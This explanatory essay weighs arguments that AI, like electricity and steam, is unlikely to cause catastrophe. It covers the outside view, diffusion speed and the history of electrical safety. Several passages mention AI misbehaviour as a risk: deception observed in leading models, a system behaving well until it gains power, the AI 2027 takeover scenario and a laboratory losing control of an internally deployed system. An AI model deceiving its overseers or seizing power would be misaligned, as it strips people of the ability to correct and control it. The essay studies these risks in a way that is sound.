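# Reference-class arguments about catastrophic risk from general-purpose technologies

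## How an argument from past technologies works

A reference-class argument uses the outcomes of similar past cases to predict the outcome of a new one. Insurers reason this way about drivers, and doctors about patients. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), one such argument starts from electricity, steam power and computing. Each changed work and daily life across whole economies and brought accidents and upheaval, but none ended civilisation. The argument is that AI is the same kind of technology, so it probably won't end civilisation either.

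People mostly make this argument in reply to warnings from some AI researchers, who have said for years that the systems they build could one day kill everyone. Those warnings reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". The science writer Philip Ball recounts the episode in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, and complains that hardly anyone asked why the people who make a technology should know best about its dangers. His complaint is the second half of the argument from past technologies,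 which is that even if AI's inventors are alarmed, inventors are not especially good at foreseeing where their inventions lead.

### The argument as people make it

In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, the business scholar Amar Bhidé argues that experts who put AI on a par with nuclear annihilation ignore how gradually technologies develop. He writes that steam engines, aeroplanes, computers, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines all evolved over a long time through the efforts of many people, with nobody in command. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity, in an essay that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has circulated.

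A more popular version appears in Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, which lists nine things that once frightened people: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games and the internet. All nine are now part of ordinary life, and the article concludes that there is "little reason to think AI will be the exception".

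In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron lists warnings from Hinton and other eminent figures in AI and replies, "We have heard this before." He points out that in 1946 a committee of atomic scientists under Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", which they have not done.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He argues that nobody can see ahead any better now, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

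Put together, these pieces make an argument with five premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, as electricity, steam power and computing are.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies caused no civilisation-ending catastrophe.
3. AI resembles them in the respects that matter for catastrophe.
4. So the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe is low.
5. Warnings from AI's developers do not overturn this, because inventors judge the later consequences of their inventions badly.

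Premise 4 is strictly speaking a conclusion from the first three, but it is listed separately because it contains a step that is easy to miss. It moves from what has happened (premise 2) to how likely something is. That step requires an additional rule for deriving a probability from a record with no catastrophes.

Very few people assert all five claims. Bhidé relies on the resemblance between AI and technologies that evolved slowly. Cowen's argument depends very little on the historical record, since his main claim is that no one can foresee the long-run effects of radical technologies. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He also thinks AI is a transformational advance that will cause a good deal of disruption, so someone can accept the argument and still think AI is important.

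Cowen and Ball also hold different versions of premise 5, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. Cowen thinks everyone shares the blindness, including the people who build AI. Ball doubts the builders in particular. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of its own genius, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how news coverage determines who counts as an expert.

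Some writers argue from the record of past alarms rather than past technologies. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes a British prime minister's forecast, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards a nuclear third world war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming to the list of things that people predicted would end civilisation but that so far have not. These histories count predictions of doom and how often they came true, so they bear more on how far to trust a warning (premise 5) than on how dangerous general-purpose technologies have been (premise 2). The Palladium article also grants that each prediction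 has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the trend.

Premise 5 has become more important as the people giving the warnings have changed. In TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a columnist who expects the panic to pass concedes that the loudest warnings now come from the people building AI, whereas warnings about earlier technologies came from outside moralists. The columnist calls this "a genuinely new development worth watching".

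### The outside view and the inside view

The method behind the argument comes from the psychology of judgement. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, observed that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they focus on the plan in front of them and neglect the statistics of the past.

The standard example is a school textbook on judgement and decision making, which a team in Israel began writing in the 1970s under Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from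 the same point. Fox said that around 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken between seven and ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that Fox himself was surprised, because his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He had never connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

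The teams that Fox remembered were a **reference class**, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to predict its outcome. The 40 per cent was a **base rate**, the share of cases in the class that had the outcome of interest, in this case failure to finish. A forecast from that record is an **outside view**. The team's first estimate, based on the number of chapters left and their writing speed so far, was an **inside view**, a forecast from the causal details of the case.

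Fox's last answer shows how the two kinds of forecast can be combined. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, the best guess for someone who knows only which category a case belongs to, and then adjusts it for what is special about the case. A somewhat weak team should expect to do somewhat worse than its reference class. Team quality is a relevant difference, meaning one that changes the probability of the outcome, while the colour of the textbook's cover presumably isn't. Much of the dispute about AI and electricity is over which differences between them are relevant in this sense.

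People also use the phrase "outside view" for much more than this procedure, as its entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, acknowledges. They apply it to trend lines, deference to experts and the feeling that something sounds too strange to be true. None of these involves counting similar cases, so evidence for using reference classes doesn't automatically support these other methods.

### Where the method has worked

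Kahneman writes that the accuracy of Fox's figures in his story was "surely a fluke" and should not count as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that, with a "properly chosen" reference class, the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside view isn't even close.

Better evidence comes from fields where forecasters can check their results. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* presents the first practical use of reference class forecasting in project management, focusing on transport. Transport planners can compare what many finished projects cost with what their promoters promised. Forecasting tournaments are another such field. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known ones, and his co-author Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Most tournament questions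 had answers within about a year, so forecasters who chose a bad reference class found out quickly.

The method has earned its reputation in areas with many similar cases, recorded outcomes, and feedback that comes soon enough to correct mistakes. General-purpose technologies are much rarer than road schemes and their consequences take decades to appear, so applying the method to them extends it beyond those conditions.

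There is a reasonable case for extending the argument to new technologies. According to an article in McKinsey Quarterly on taking the outside view, a reference class may hold "five cases or 500", and forecasters can find one even for a ground-breaking innovation. Its example is EMI, the Beatles' record company, which invested heavily in a new medical scanner in the 1970s. EMI relied on an inside view, had little experience of the diagnostics business, and came to regret the investment. Although the scanner was new, other companies had already entered unfamiliar markets with promising inventions, and EMI could have used them as a reference class.

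In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff makes a similar case for AI itself. He collects reference classes for the danger from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would outperform people in every area. He accepts that such a system is "in a real sense unprecedented", but argues that it makes sense to begin a new problem with an approach that has worked on problems where people could observe the results, as long as the base rate is treated as a starting point for further discussion.

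### What makes a technology general-purpose

The class in premise 1 comes from economics. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology and gave three criteria for it. The technology is pervasive, meaning that most sectors of the economy use it. It can keep improving technically. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that it prompts inventions in the fields that use it, and those inventions make it more valuable. Electricity is the standard example. Factories, homes and hospitals adopted it, generation and transmission improved for decades, and it made the electric motor, the refrigerator and the X-ray machine worth developing.

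In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) go through equivalent criteria for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code.

The evidence cited on AI's pervasiveness is mixed and depends on who is surveyed. A representative survey by the US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of firms were using AI of any kind in March 2026. A few months earlier, a McKinsey survey that heavily over-represents large corporations had reported 88 per cent. In late 2025, half of American workers told Gallup that they had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

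The evidence of improvement is stronger. The cost of training a model of a given size halved roughly every eight months up to 2024. A graphics chip that sold for $299 in 2024 could do about fifty times as many calculations per second as one that sold for $349 in 2007. Baily and colleagues cite chat interfaces, assistants built into programming and office software, and agents that can do tasks such as filing an insurance claim as examples of further inventions. They conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reaches a similar conclusion.

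Before ChatGPT was released, the innovation economists Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) checked AI against the criteria for a general-purpose technology and called the label premature, and possibly wrong in the long run. They note that a technology can be influential without being general-purpose. If they are right, the argument from past technologies would need a different reference class, which would have a different historical record. Writers who make the argument already differ on which technologies belong in the class: Bhidé's list includes antibiotics, Cowen's includes fire, and Dossier's includes the bicycle.

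All three criteria concern economic growth, not danger, because economists devised the concept to explain growth. A technology could meet all three whether it is harmless or deadly, so premise 1 alone is little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The argument relies on premise 3 to connect general-purpose technologies to that risk.

### Ordinary harm, catastrophe and extinction

The argument looks stronger for some outcomes than for others. Ordinary harm covers the injuries, lost jobs, frauds and local disasters that come with most powerful technologies. From here on, **catastrophe** means harm to a large share of humanity. Extinction is the death of every human being. Permanent loss of human control means that people no longer decide their own future, though they may survive. Writers on AI often use "existential risk" to cover both extinction and permanent loss of control.

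If the outcome is ordinary harm, premise 2 is false, since past technologies caused plenty of it. Cowen himself counts the wars of religion and the bloodshed of the seventeenth century among the printing press's harms, though he judges the press well worth having. If the outcome is extinction, nobody disputes that no past technology has caused it. For outcomes between these two, the number of technologies that qualify depends on how large the harm must be and how directly the technology must have caused it.

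Writers don't always keep to one kind of outcome. Most of the fears in Dossier's list were about memory, morals, leisure and posture, including a fear that cycling would disfigure riders' faces. Mueller's examples are about the end of civilisation. If a fear of the first kind proved unfounded, that is some evidence about similar fears, such as the worry that AI will fill the culture with synthetic rubbish, but it may or may not be evidence about extinction.

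Freitas-Groff's estimates vary widely with the outcome chosen. He combines his reference classes in several ways and gets average probabilities of about 0.03 to 4 per cent for human extinction from AGI by 2070. His averages for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control are about 16 to 26 per cent. He notes that such control is a broader outcome than existential risk, because it could in principle go well for people, and that extinction is a narrower one, because it excludes permanent disempowerment. A low probability of extinction therefore does not show that humanity is unlikely to lose control.

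### What would test each premise

The premises can fail one at a time, and different evidence bears on each.

| Premise | What it depends on | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a general-purpose technology | Whether this is the most informative class for AI, or another fits better | Other reference classes and the numbers they give; How the choice of class is defended and attacked |
| 2. Earlier ones caused no civilisation-ending catastrophe | What actually followed from steam, electricity, computing and the rest, and which technologies belong on the list | What the record of electricity and other technologies contains |
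| 3. AI resembles them in what matters | Whether AI will spread as slowly as they did, and whether it has dangerous features that they lacked | The argument that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did; Differences that could make AI an exception |
| 4. So the probability is low | The rule that turns a record without catastrophes into a number | From a record without catastrophe to a probability |
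| 5. Developers' warnings do not overturn this | How well past inventors and alarmists foresaw consequences, and what AI developers know that others don't | How past warnings and inventors' forecasts turned out; What AI developers' warnings are worth as evidence |

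## The argument that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did

Premise 3 of the argument from past technologies is that AI resembles them in the respects that matter for catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for this premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their case is about speed. Electricity took decades to spread through the economy. If AI does the same, they argue, people will meet its dangers a few at a time and can correct their mistakes before they become disasters.

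"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal, and it says AI could eventually automate most cognitive work. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The paper describes today's AI and predicts how it will develop, but it also argues that people can and should stay in control of AI and treat it as a tool.

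### Four stages between an invention and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require firms, habits and laws to change. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan's examples are an AI code editor for a product and people making simple apps with AI for early adoption.

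Different factors limit the speed of each stage. At the invention stage, they include computing costs and researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on these limits because they think AI's effects would arrive slowly even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The argument depends more on the limits on developing products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but they have to do it on real roads, where safety limits how much each new version can drive. That process took over two decades. Most organisations also run partly on knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers may have to learn each industry's work separately.

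Adoption is slow because people need time to change how they work. Diffusion is slower still, because it can depend on institutions that are hard to reform. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are most dangerous. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A more complex hospital tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could use the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

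The stages also depend on each other. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that products need better methods, but developers learn how to improve the methods only by watching people use the products. If that is right, faster laboratory research can't speed up the whole sequence by much.

### What delayed the gains from electricity

The historical evidence comes mainly from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the account of David's argument in History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Economists in the 1980s were similarly puzzled that computers seemed to be in use everywhere but had not raised measured productivity. David proposed that the two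 puzzles had the same explanation.

A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shafting, and owners stacked the floors to limit the length of the shafts. Many of the first owners to electrify installed an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, an arrangement called group drive that brought them little benefit.

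The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, lists its advantages. Without overhead shafting, buildings could be lighter, cheaper and single-storey. Managers could arrange machines to suit the flow of materials and stop one section for repairs without stopping the whole mill. Learning to run such a factory took years of experiment and required new ways of hiring and training. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of David, the productivity gains did not appear until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station.

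Other histories give a similar timescale. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, writes that factories moved from shafts and belts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930. He found that electric drive saved energy, but that producing more with the same capital and labour mattered more. Steam had spread more slowly, taking about a century to overtake water power in the United States, around 1870. It then remained the main source of power for only about fifty years.

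These dates don't show that general-purpose technologies always need forty years. David (1989), in *Computer and Dynamo*, describes the shift between technological regimes as "contingent" and "path-dependent", meaning that its course depends on circumstances and earlier choices. In the shorter version of the paper, David (1990) notes that computers had already spread faster than dynamos had at a comparable stage.

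The cause of the delay is also in some dispute. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares North Carolina factories that used electricity between 1905 and 1926 with those that used other power sources. Electrification brought large productivity gains, yet many owners didn't adopt it. Factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, and so were incorporated firms, which probably found it easier to raise capital. These findings don't refute David, since the data begin more than twenty years after the first power stations, when engineers knew much more about using motors well. But they suggest that money and infrastructure also slowed adoption, and that redesign explains only part of the delay.

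If factories were slow to adopt electricity mainly because owners had to rethink production, AI should face a similar delay, because offices and hospitals will have to rethink their work too. If the main obstacles were power lines and capital, the comparison is weaker, because most firms can use AI with the computers and internet connections they already have.

David measured how long the benefits of electricity took to arrive, which is a further problem with using this history as evidence about danger. A live wire could kill someone in 1882 no matter how badly the factory was laid out, so a long delay in productivity gains doesn't show that the harms were equally late.

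### How slow diffusion would lower the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the slower AI spreads, the more chances people have to prevent harm. In a September 2025 newsletter post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restated their view that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events lies between a new capability and its effect on society. People can intervene at each link by testing a product, limiting what it has access to, monitoring it, making its owner liable for damage or banning it from certain jobs.

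The argument is most convincing for accidents. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, and regulation eventually made them pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Waymo, which they describe as the most careful company, had the best safety record. They admit that social media went differently. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, and regulators were slow to act.

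"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but spam filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. Similarly, the paper favours guarding against biological weapons mainly by screening purchases of dangerous materials. This part of its case depends least on slow diffusion, because criminals don't have to wait for institutions to reorganise before using AI.

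Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" to mean that an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In the classic example, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that a system that took instructions so literally would fail long before anyone gave it that much power. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would soon send it back for repair. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would not fail early in this way, and they acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They consider deception an important engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

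*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4 hitting the Earth, which astronomers in early 2025 put at about 2 per cent until better measurements resolved the question. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum essay, a blogger who writes as oliviahelens objects that AI is more like nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of future decisions about deployment that no measurement today can reveal.

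Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge "obvious differences" between AI and past technologies, and claim only that the similarities are enough to expect the usual pattern of diffusion unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They accept that a sufficiently dominant company could bring down civilisation before the market punished it for carelessness, and that regulators might act too late if adoption were fast enough. They also deny that there is any useful reference class for AI risk, so they reject the inference from the historical record to a low probability of catastrophe. People who cite them in support of premise 4 are adding that inference themselves.

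### How fast AI is spreading

The best-known evidence for rapid adoption is a study by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of these people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. PCs were also expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little or nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by intensity of use.

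Their September 2025 guide says that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

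In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better parallels than the PC, and these spread over years rather than decades. The blogger adds that surveys of adults leave out the AI that companies build into their own systems and probably miss the heaviest users. The first objection is reasonable when applied to how quickly people start using a technology, but it doesn't show how long firms take to reorganise around one.

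By 2026, the Census Bureau had reported that 17 per cent of American firms used AI, less than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. David reported a 1989 estimate that only 10 per cent of the world's businesses used computers, nearly two decades after the first microprocessors. The comparison makes AI's spread look relatively faster because one figure covers the United States and the other the whole world. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that AI, measured by use, is spreading as slowly as the dynamo did.

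Adoption figures don't measure whether firms have reorganised production around AI. A firm can answer yes to the Census question without having changed how it works, and most of the workers who told Gallup they had used AI did not use it every day. AI companies' revenue doesn't measure reorganisation either, since a firm pays for its subscriptions whether or not it has redesigned anything around them.

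The wider economy may also hold AI back. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, which holds that a complicated process can go no faster than its weakest or least replaceable part. If AI made all software free, a company building a factory would still have to wait for permits, concrete and electricians.

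Software is the most likely exception. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that better AI methods had not removed the need for programmers to write most of a product by hand. A year later oliviahelens wrote that this was already false, and reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90 per cent of its own code. An AI company has unusually good access to AI and strong reasons to use it, so the figure is weak evidence about other businesses. It still matters because AI companies are software companies, and if they reorganise first, AI research may speed up while hospitals and insurers are still deciding which AI products to buy.

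The prediction of slow reorganisation has held so far for most of the economy, but it is too early to test it properly. ChatGPT is nearly four years old, which puts AI about where electricity was in 1885, when it would have been very hard to guess what a factory would look like in 1925.

### From gradual change to a normal technology

*AI is Not Normal Technology* mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't follow even if they are right about speed. As the blogger reads them, they argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually, so AI is continuous with earlier technologies and therefore normal. The blogger accepts that they are probably nearer right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But slow adoption is evidence about institutions, and little evidence about the technology they are adopting. Electricity may show that general-purpose technologies take a long time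 to reshape economies without showing that AI belongs in the same class, since AI could replace human thinking where earlier technologies assisted it.

The essay's history of computer chess illustrates this well, though the blogger uses it for a slightly different purpose. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. He then argued that a human and a computer playing together would beat any computer alone. By the blogger's account, that stopped being true around 2013, 45 years after Levy's bet, when a human partner no longer improved the computer's play.

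Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because it rewards fast calculation and most real work doesn't. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, for instance, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The blogger gives protein structure prediction as a counterexample. Human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. This shows that the level at which human methods stall isn't always a natural limit, but not how many other tasks are like this one.

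The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for systems that can substitute for people in most of what they do, even if they arrive gradually over a few decades.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their claim is about the chain of causes between a capability and its effects, and they think many readers will find it so weak that it is "almost tautological". That answers the complaint about the label, but it also makes the view less useful to someone defending premise 3. To conclude from such a weak claim that AI is as safe as electricity, one also has to believe that the dangerous uses of AI will pass through the same slow stages as the profitable ones.

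*AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, denies that the slow stages will last. In it, AI takes over the world by 2030. The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from the AI Futures Project, expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

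Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system, such as the need for real-world data or permission to act. In an earlier follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argued that no capability threshold would bring sudden effects. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

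In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which narrows the dispute considerably. The remaining disagreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. All five authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. The three who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory can't produce it, because a system could reach that level only by learning from the real world, which takes time.

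Both sides mostly accept the comparison with electricity for AI as it was in 2025. They disagree about whether a company could build strong AGI before the rest of the economy had caught up. The history of factory motors has little bearing on that question, because strong AGI might be able to design better AI, which is something dynamos could not do for dynamos.

### Whether a catastrophe needs wide diffusion

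Some catastrophes could happen only if AI were used almost everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a single AI agent that controls nearly every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale. Slow adoption would make such catastrophes less likely, or at least give people a chance to notice how dependent on AI they had become.

Other routes to catastrophe need much less adoption. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists several kinds of very bad outcomes, including deliberate misuse, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. One group with one capable model could be enough for deliberate misuse. A laboratory could lose control of a system before selling it to anyone, and power concentrates most easily when few people have the technology.

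The blogger oliviahelens's main example is biological weapons. An attacker would need only a model that made it easier to design and produce a pathogen, and it wouldn't matter whether the local hospital had adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about such weapons is already online and that controls on materials and equipment work against attackers with or without AI. Their answer is serious, but it depends on those controls being good and has nothing to do with how slowly AI spreads.

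Slow diffusion could make this kind of danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI to find software flaws and screen for dangerous genetic sequences, but many of those defenders work in the sort of institutions that the two writers expect to adopt AI slowly. A small criminal group can adopt it without going through a procurement department. In the joint statement, all five authors recognise part of this problem when they say that wider use of AI may help defenders to prepare.

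How much slow diffusion lowers the total risk therefore depends on how much of that risk requires AI to be widely used. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent, and slow diffusion removes two thirds of the part that requires wide use. If that part is 1.5 percentage points, the total falls to 1 per cent. If it is only 0.5 points, the total falls to about 1.7 per cent.

Loss of control inside a laboratory is the hardest case to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a system can be extremely capable and still have no power, because power depends on what people let it do. But a company that uses AI to run its own research has already deployed it, without any customers and perhaps without outsiders knowing. In the joint statement, all five authors agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that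 this will happen, but they don't claim that slow adoption elsewhere would make it safe.

Military use, which they exclude, is similar because a government can put a system into service without waiting for the rest of the economy. According to oliviahelens, the Pentagon has already asked Anthropic for its leading model for "all lawful purposes", potentially including autonomous weapons.

Both sides think institutions need time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the ordinary obstacles to diffusion to provide much of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doesn't think anyone should count on that. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the report he published with colleagues in July called for the world's major powers to agree on a "verified slowdown", so that companies would develop more capable systems slowly and openly instead of racing in secret.

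## What the record of electricity and other technologies contains

Slow diffusion gives people time to make a technology safer, but they have to use that time. People did make electricity safer, though mostly after it had killed people. This history is good evidence that societies can learn to control a dangerous technology. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, that earlier general-purpose technologies caused no civilisation-ending catastrophe, because accidents with wires are only a small part of electricity's effects.

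### How electricity became safer

In the 1880s, companies strung wires over New York's streets with almost no rules. Telegraph and telephone lines ran close to the lines for arc street lamps, which needed thousands of volts. The insulation was poor, and a sagging wire could electrify others nearby. In October 1889, John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, died after touching a telegraph wire that should have been harmless but had come into contact with a high-voltage line elsewhere along its length. His body hung in the wires above a busy Manhattan street while a crowd watched.

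Newspapers ran headlines such as "Electric Wire Slaughter" and "Electric Murder". Some of the fear far exceeded the danger. One expert warned that a man could drop dead from ringing a doorbell, and some New Yorkers refused to have doorbell wires in their homes.

The city wanted the wires underground. Western Union and the electric companies used court injunctions to delay the move but couldn't stop it. Most of the city's electrical network was off for a short time in 1889 and 1890 during the work, and candles and gas lamps lit most of the New Year celebrations.

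It is hard to say exactly how much safer electricity has become, because the United States did not collect annual death statistics until 1900, and at first they covered only some states and cities. In recent years electricity has killed roughly 150 American workers a year, not counting deaths at home. More than 300 million people now use it all day, so the risk per user is almost certainly far lower than in 1889, when few people had electricity.

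Businesses also used the accidents against their competitors. Thomas Edison's company sold low-voltage direct current. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which transformers can raise to a high voltage for long distances and lower again for use in buildings. Edison cited the deaths in New York as a reason to "prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents". He opposed burying the wires, which would have made high-voltage lines of both kinds safer, and said it would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. He was right that high-voltage wires were killing people, but his proposed ban would also have removed his main competitor.

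Gas companies also campaigned against electricity, since customers who feared it were likely to keep buying gas. They warned about the "mystic nerve energy of electric wires", although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones. Neither campaign worked for long, and alternating current became the standard.

Less famous engineers and insurers did more for safety. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' body, issued rules for electrical installations in 1881. In 1882 the British Parliament asked a society of telegraph engineers and electricians for rules on the fire risks of electric lighting, and these grew into Britain's present wiring code. American engineers and insurers agreed on a national code in 1897. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers had set up to test wires, sockets and switches, published its first list of approved devices in 1898.

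Insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed the rules and used approved parts, so even owners who cared nothing for safety had a reason to hire a competent electrician. Edison's company also helped by training electricians and publishing a manual that the rest of the industry copied.

These measures worked because the harm was easy to trace. Feeks died holding the wire that killed him, and when a badly wired building burned down, an insurer had to pay. The remedies were also fairly cheap, and one city or insurer could introduce them without waiting for the rest of the world. By contrast, the smoke from coal-fired power stations drifted away from the people who produced it, and insurers lost no money when it was released.

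### The list of 24 technologies

The fullest list of general-purpose technologies comes from *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. *Position* (2023), a paper on common claims about language models, confirms that the list has 24 entries. They range from the domestication of plants, through writing, bronze, printing and the steam engine, to biotechnology and nanotechnology. Some online versions have 26 because someone has added money and artificial intelligence, but a list used to predict what AI will do shouldn't include AI.

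Historians have disputed from the start which technologies count as general-purpose. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships and the wheel qualify when the screw, the pulley and the ball bearing do not, and doubted that "factory production" was definite enough to count as a technique. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, complains that economists keep identifying more of these technologies, including whole bodies of knowledge such as chemical engineering. He quotes Paul David and Gavin Wright's worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

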